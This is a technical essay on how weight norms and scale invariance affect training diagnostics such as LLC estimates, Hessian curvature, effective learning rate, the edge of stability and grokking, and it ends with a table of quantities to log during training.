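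A different measure, which Ji and colleagues call the gain Fisher, did track individual components. It is the second derivative, at g = 0, of the KL divergence caused by scaling a component's output by 1 + g. Its changes had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the component's own effect and only 0.12 with the median effect. The close match is partly expected, because reducing an output slightly is a mild form of removing it. The gain Fisher doesn't depend on the coordinates of the weights, so rescaling or mixing the value and output matrices of a head leaves it unchanged. In a network that normalizes each component's output, it would be zero for every component, like the Fisher–Rao norm of scale-invariant weights.

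These results come from one model and one synthetic task. A second batch of inputs gave nearly the same Fisher traces, but this only confirms that the measurements are repeatable.

### What would make a stage boundary credible

The most direct control is to recompute the curve with γ and the step size rescaled to match the scale of the weights at each checkpoint. If a boundary reflects a change in the function, a jump of similar size should appear at the same step. If the jump disappears, it was probably caused by the growth of the weights.

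A second control changes the scale of the weights while keeping the function fixed. The researcher makes several copies of one checkpoint from before the boundary, rescales the weights in each copy along their symmetries until their norms match those at a later checkpoint, and confirms that the loss hasn't changed. The LLC estimates of these copies form a curve that reflects scale alone. If this curve has the same turn as the original, the turn is not evidence of a new stage.

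In a batch-normalized network, this works for every filter if the stored means and variances are recomputed. In a pre-norm transformer, one can match the common scale of everything that writes into the residual stream, and the balance between query and key matrices and between value and output matrices. The remaining differences in norm can change the function, so the control shouldn't remove them.

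Neither control shows whether the sampler stayed close to the checkpoint. The average loss during sampling and the displacement relative to the size of the weights are enough to check this. If the loss is near that of random guessing, the estimate is not local, even with a rescaled γ and a smooth curve.

The boundary should also coincide with a change in something other than the LLC, such as a behaviour or the effect of removing a component. The comparison should use changes between neighbouring checkpoints, because two quantities that both drift during training can be highly correlated without changing at the same time. Hoogland and colleagues have good evidence of this kind for the language model, where previous-token heads and induction heads form in the third and fourth stages. They have less evidence for the last stage of either network, where they found a boundary but no accompanying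 change.

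## Weight norms and curvature as training monitors

The controls for a stage boundary remove the scale of the weights. But people who watch a training run often want to know whether the next update will lower the loss, overshoot or do almost nothing. A measure that predicts this has to depend on the scale of the weights, because the optimizer updates the raw weights.

On the toy loss we can work out a gradient descent step exactly. At norm ρ and angle θ, the gradient is perpendicular to the weights and has length |sin θ|/ρ, so a step of size η turns the weights to the angle

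θ − arctan(η sin θ/ρ²)

With η = 0.02 and a starting angle of 0.1 radians, the new angle is 0.098 at ρ = 1, 0.05 at ρ = 0.2 and −0.57 at ρ = 0.05. The function before the step is the same in each case. The raw curvature at the minimum is 1, 25 and 400 respectively, which predicts the three outcomes. Spherical sharpness is 1 in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them.

### The same path at another scale

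Take a scale-invariant group, multiply its weights by c and multiply the step size by c². The gradient becomes c times smaller, so the next point is

cw − c²η∇L(w)/c = c(w − η∇L(w))

This is c times the next point of the original run. The same holds at every later step, so the weights in both runs have the same direction at each step and the networks compute the same functions. Weight decay of strength β multiplies the weights by 1 − ηβ at each step, so β must be divided by c² to keep ηβ fixed.

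The two runs have the same effective learning rate, η/‖w‖², and the same value of ηλ₁, the step size times the largest Hessian eigenvalue. The product ηλ₁ equals the effective learning rate, which describes how fast the optimizer moves, times the spherical sharpness ‖w‖²λ₁, which describes the function.

Itin (2026) proves in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* that the correspondence remains exact when the network also trains weights that are not scale-invariant, as long as those weights' optimizer settings stay fixed. Different groups of weights then have different learning rates, so multiplying the full Hessian by a single learning rate η does not give an invariant quantity. The largest eigenvalue is invariant if one first multiplies each weight's row and column in the Hessian by the square root of that weight's learning rate.

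Adam and RMSProp already compensate for one factor of c, up to the small constant in their denominators. The step size therefore has to grow by c instead of c², and the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖, as *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* derives for both optimizers. For curvature, Itin puts Adam's denominators into a diagonal matrix P and multiplies η by the largest eigenvalue of P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2). Rescaling divides P by c and H by c², which divides the eigenvalue by c, so the product stays the same when η grows by c. The formula treats P as fixed, though P changes during training.

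### How the norm settles

Plain SGD with weight decay settles at the norm derived earlier, ‖w‖⁴ = ηG²/(2β), where G is the typical gradient length at norm 1. The effective learning rate is then √(2ηβ)/G, and each step turns the weights by about

ηG/‖w‖² = √(2ηβ) radians

The angle a group of weights turns each step doesn't depend on the size of its gradients, because a group with large gradients grows in norm until it turns as slowly as the others. With η = 0.1 and β = 0.0005, the angle is 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees.

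*L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* gives the effective learning rate at equilibrium as √(η/β), where η is the learning rate and β is the weight decay, but its formula for the weight norm implies √(ηβ). Its experiments support the second expression, since the best learning rate for SGD on CIFAR-10 was inversely proportional to the weight decay, which keeps ηβ constant. Resetting the weights to length 1 after every update almost removed the effect of weight decay on the test error.

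*Rotational Equilibrium* extends the calculation to other optimizers by treating the updates as a random walk driven by minibatch noise. In the table, m is the momentum coefficient, C is the number of weights in the group, and S is the sum of their typical gradient sizes at norm 1.

| Optimizer | Norm at equilibrium | Turn per step |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | (ηG²/(2β(1 − m)))^(1/4) | √(2ηβ/(1 + m)) |
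| AdamW | √(ηC/(2β)) | √(2ηβ(1 − m)/(1 + m)) |
| Adam with an L2 penalty | (ηS/(2β))^(1/3) | (2η²β/S)^(1/3) · √(C(1 − m)/(1 + m)) |

The AdamW row has no gradient term. At η = 0.001 and β = 0.1, a typical weight settles at about 0.07 whatever the layer has learned, so the settled norm of a scale-invariant group gives no information about the function. Under Adam with an L2 penalty, groups with different gradients rotate at different rates. *Rotational Equilibrium* links part of AdamW's advantage over Adam with an L2 penalty to this imbalance.

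Under AdamW, the squared norm moves about a fraction 2ηβ of the remaining distance to its target at each step, so it settles with a time constant of 5,000 steps in the example. When the learning rate falls late in training, the target changes and the norm approaches it more slowly, so the norm can lag far behind.

A network can also keep changing while its weight norm stays steady. Itin derives an exact average balance between norm growth and decay for each scale-invariant group of weights, but the direction of the weights can keep drifting under this balance. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the sequence of weights still looked statistically different forwards and backwards in time.

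### The edge of stability

Near a minimum with curvature μ in some direction, a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement in that direction by 1 − ημ. The displacement shrinks if ημ is below 2, but changes sign and grows at every step if ημ is above 2.

Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, describe the edge of stability, a regime that Cohen and colleagues had observed in experiments with full-batch gradient descent. The largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian tended to rise to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stay there. The loss went up and down over short periods but kept falling in the long run.

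At the edge, the largest raw eigenvalue mostly reveals the learning rate. Two such runs whose learning rates differ by a factor of 10 have eigenvalues that differ by a factor of 10, whichever solutions they found. For a fully scale-invariant network, however, λ₁ ≈ 2/η implies

‖w‖²λ₁ ≈ 2‖w‖²/η

so the norm alone gives the spherical sharpness. If the norm shrinks at constant η while the run stays at the edge, the function is getting flatter. Away from the edge, a shrinking norm has no such meaning.

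Momentum changes the threshold for ηλ₁. Itin gives it as 2(1 + m)/(1 − m) when momentum averages past gradients and 2(1 + m) when it sums them. At m = 0.9 these are 38 and 3.8, so a logged value of ηλ₁ is hard to interpret without knowing which form the software uses.

Lyu and colleagues show how weight decay brings a normalized network to the edge and what happens there:

1. Near a minimum the gradient is small, so weight decay shortens the weights and the effective learning rate rises.
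2. When it reaches 2 divided by the spherical sharpness, the weights start jumping from one side of the minimum to the other along the steepest direction.
3. Larger jumps bring larger gradients, which lengthen the weights and lower the effective learning rate. The jumps shrink, and the cycle repeats.
4. Because the loss isn't exactly quadratic, each pair of jumps also moves the weights slightly along the set of minima, toward lower spherical sharpness.

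The toy loss goes through the first three steps. With η = 0.02 and ηβ = 0.001, weights of length 1 near the minimum take about 2,300 updates to shrink to ρ = 0.1, where ηλ₁ is 2. If we instead start at ρ = 0.05 and an angle of 0.1, two gradient descent updates lengthen the weights to 0.18 and reduce η/ρ² from 8 to 0.6. The fourth step has no effect here because the toy loss has only one minimizing direction.

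The theorem behind the fourth step covers full-batch gradient descent with small ηβ on a smooth loss in which every weight is scale-invariant and the steepest direction is unique. Lyu and colleagues apply it to batch-normalized linear regression with more features than examples. There the drift leads to the linear model with the shortest coefficient vector among all that fit the data, whereas gradient flow can stop at any of them.

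Lyu and colleagues also trained a fully scale-invariant VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. It fitted the training set after about 680 steps. Over the next 47,000 steps or so, spherical sharpness kept falling and test accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.0%. Training then became unstable, and accuracy reached 84.3%. Accuracy stopped at 66.4% without weight decay and was 56.8% without normalization. These ablations support the claim that normalization and weight decay work together, but most of the improvement came with the instability, which the theorem doesn't describe. They leave SGD to future work and expect that its noise may favour a different measure of sharpness.

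In ReLU networks, the logged curvature may be incomplete. Automatic differentiation computes it with each neuron's on or off state held fixed, so it misses the jump in slope when an update switches a neuron. In Itin's CIFAR-10 tests, these switches caused most of the error in the quadratic approximation of the change in loss over a step.

### Matching the effective learning rate in language models

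Most transformer weights are not scale-invariant on their own, so the argument for η/‖w‖ doesn't strictly apply to language models. Liu and colleagues tested whether the ratio works anyway. They chose one schedule for the effective learning rate η/‖W‖ and produced it in several ways. The reference run used an ordinary learning-rate schedule. In the others, the learning rate followed a linear increase, a linear decrease or a sine wave, and after each update they rescaled the matrices to the norm that kept the ratio on schedule. All runs in a comparison had the same initial weights and data order.

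Their collapse error is the average absolute difference between two smoothed loss curves after warm-up. For a Llama-style model with 124 million parameters, it was 0.0018 to 0.0026 nats. Across 26 comparisons, covering three optimizers and models of up to about a billion parameters, the median was 0.0025 and every value was below 0.005. By comparison, changing the random seed for the initial weights gave a difference of 0.011, and changing the data order gave 0.016. This comparison is lenient because the matched runs shared the same seeds, which removed that source of variation between them.

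A second experiment by Liu and colleagues avoids that problem. They removed weight decay from a run, which changed its loss curve substantially. They then adjusted only the learning rate to match the original run's effective learning rate, and the two loss curves agreed to within 0.0048. Weight decay therefore affected the loss almost entirely by changing the effective learning rate.

Exact symmetry can't fully explain why the ratio works so well. Removing query-key normalization raised the average collapse error from 0.0023 to 0.0052. Fixing the gains of the remaining RMSNorm layers as well raised it to 0.018, although fixed gains bring the model closer to scale invariance. The error also grew from 0.0028 to 0.0075 when the learning rate and norm oscillated together 32 times during training instead of twice. Liu and colleagues have no explanation yet for the ratio's success.

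The ratio also helps predict the loss curve. A formula fitted to runs with and without weight decay was applied to runs that held each matrix at a fixed norm. Its typical error was 0.021 with the effective learning rate as input and 0.251 with the ordinary learning rate.

Liu and colleagues limit their claim to the loss, since matching loss curves don't guarantee the same internal representations. Still, their matched runs would make a good test for complexity measures. If two runs have nearly the same loss throughout training but very different weight norms, and their raw curvature or LLC estimates differ widely, scale is the first explanation to rule out.

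### Weight norm as a signal of grokking

In grokking, a network memorizes its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time and then abruptly generalizes. The standard example is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number p.

*Omnigrok* (2022) uses the weight norm to explain the delay between memorization and generalization. It separates the weights into a norm and a direction and compares the training and test losses of trained solutions at each norm. Training loss is high below some critical norm and low everywhere above it, while test loss is low only near that norm. A network that starts with large weights can therefore memorize at once, but it generalizes only after regularization has slowly shrunk the weights. This explanation can't apply to a fully scale-invariant network, because changing the norm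 of its weights doesn't change either loss.

In networks where the weight norm matters, it usually falls before the network generalizes. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 20 runs, and in all 14 that had a clear delay between memorization and generalization, the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization. The norm at memorization did not predict how long grokking would take (rank correlation 0.06), but runs whose norm fell faster grokked sooner. Weight decay and learning rate both affect how fast the norm falls, so this correlation doesn't establish that a faster fall causes earlier grokking.

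Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, first measured the norm at which networks grokked without intervention. Then, after memorization, they held the total norm at a fixed multiple of that value. The table gives the median number of steps to grokking for two networks without normalization layers.

| Norm relative to its natural value at grokking | Fully connected network | Attention model |
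|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 | not reported | 99,920 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | not reported |

The networks grokked at every norm in the table, so grokking does not require a critical norm. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the norm before levelling off somewhat. Changing the delay requires a lasting intervention, since after a single rescaling the norm drifted back and the timing hardly changed.

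Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, attribute grokking to the effective learning rate instead. Their small transformer without layer normalization generalized quickly and reliably when they kept resetting its weights to their original norm, so the norm didn't have to fall. But the effective learning rate can't explain the delays in the table. At relative norm 1.30, an eightfold higher learning rate gives an η/‖w‖ about five times that of the first row, yet the fully connected network still needed 16,893 steps. Without normalization, the norm also changes the network's function, most directly through the size of the logits, and η/‖w‖ doesn't account for this effect.

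### What normalization leaves of the signal

Adding layer normalization changed both sets of results. In Truong and colleagues' attention model, the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% across training-set sizes. The norm of the output matrix, which comes after the last normalization layer and sets the scale of the logits, varied by only 3–5%. Holding any single group's norm fixed changed the time to grokking by at most about a factor of two.

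Attention is an exception to Truong and colleagues' conclusion that the scale of the weights before a normalization layer doesn't affect the function and is free to drift. Lyle and colleagues found that a transformer with layer normalization failed to generalize when they held its matrix norms fixed, even at a high effective learning rate. They explain that layer normalization made the inputs to attention larger, so each token attended to very few others, and the fixed query and key matrices could not shrink to correct this. Applying weight decay to the normalization gains solved the problem. The attention scores depend on the gains and the two matrices together, so a norm that leaves out the gains can miss a change in those scores.

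Lyle and colleagues could also choose when grokking happened. They first trained at a learning rate too low for it, for several hundred thousand steps in some runs, and then raised the rate. A peak of 0.01 changed the network's features and led to generalization, but a peak of 0.001 did neither.

For scale-invariant weights, the norm helps determine how fast their direction changes, but we can't use it to tell how close the network is to generalizing.

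### The LLC during grokking

The LLC is a possible progress signal whose definition doesn't involve the weight norm. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a high LLC to a generalizing one with a low LLC. They trained two-layer networks with the activation x² and no normalization on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. The LLC estimate, computed from training data alone, peaked and then fell as validation accuracy rose.

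Their formulas don't predict this fall. For 1,024 hidden neurons, the formula for a typical generalizing solution gives an LLC of 80,896, while the one for memorizing solutions gives at most 27,136. The two values aren't directly comparable, because the memorizing formula treats the first layer as frozen. Cullen and colleagues note that a trained network can have a lower LLC than the typical value, for instance if it uses fewer distinct neurons. The evidence for a decrease therefore comes from the LLC estimates, not the formulas.

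The trace of the Hessian and the LLC estimate both fell during the transition, so for that period the experiment can't show whether the function became simpler or the scale changed. After accuracy had levelled off, the trace rose while the estimate kept falling. As in Hoogland and colleagues' regression model, these opposite movements make a common change of scale an unlikely explanation for the late phase. Repeating the experiment with normalization layers, and with sampler settings that adjust to the weight norm, would test whether the LLC estimate is a useful signal in networks where the norm no longer is.

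### What to log

The log needs a separate entry for each group of weights that has its own free scale.

| Quantity | What it can show | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Norm ‖w‖ | Whether the group is growing, shrinking or steady | Not a measure of complexity for scale-invariant weights |
| η/‖w‖² for SGD, η/‖w‖ for Adam | How fast updates can turn the weights, and whether two runs train at the same pace | Doesn't show whether the changes help |
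| Angle between weights a fixed number of steps apart | How far the direction actually moved, including the effect of momentum | Mixes noise with progress |
| η‖∇L‖²/(2β‖w‖²), using minibatch gradients | Whether growth and decay balance; it averages about 1 at equilibrium | Holds for plain SGD only |
| ηλ₁ divided by the stability threshold | How close training is to instability | Stays near 1 at the edge, whatever the solution |
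| ‖w‖²λ₁ for the group's own Hessian block | Curvature of the function with the scale removed | Low values don't guarantee generalization |
| Output matrix with the final gains folded in | Scale of the logits, and so the confidence of the predictions | Reflects a real change in the function, so one shouldn't rescale it away |
| Query–key product with the gains folded in | How sharply attention focuses on a few tokens | Query-key normalization removes the scale of both matrices |

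Norms and angles take almost no compute, so they can be logged every few steps. Computing the eigenvalues takes many extra passes through the network, so it is more realistic to do this at a few dozen checkpoints. The log should also record the learning rate, weight decay and form of momentum at each of these points, because the thresholds and equilibrium values depend on them.
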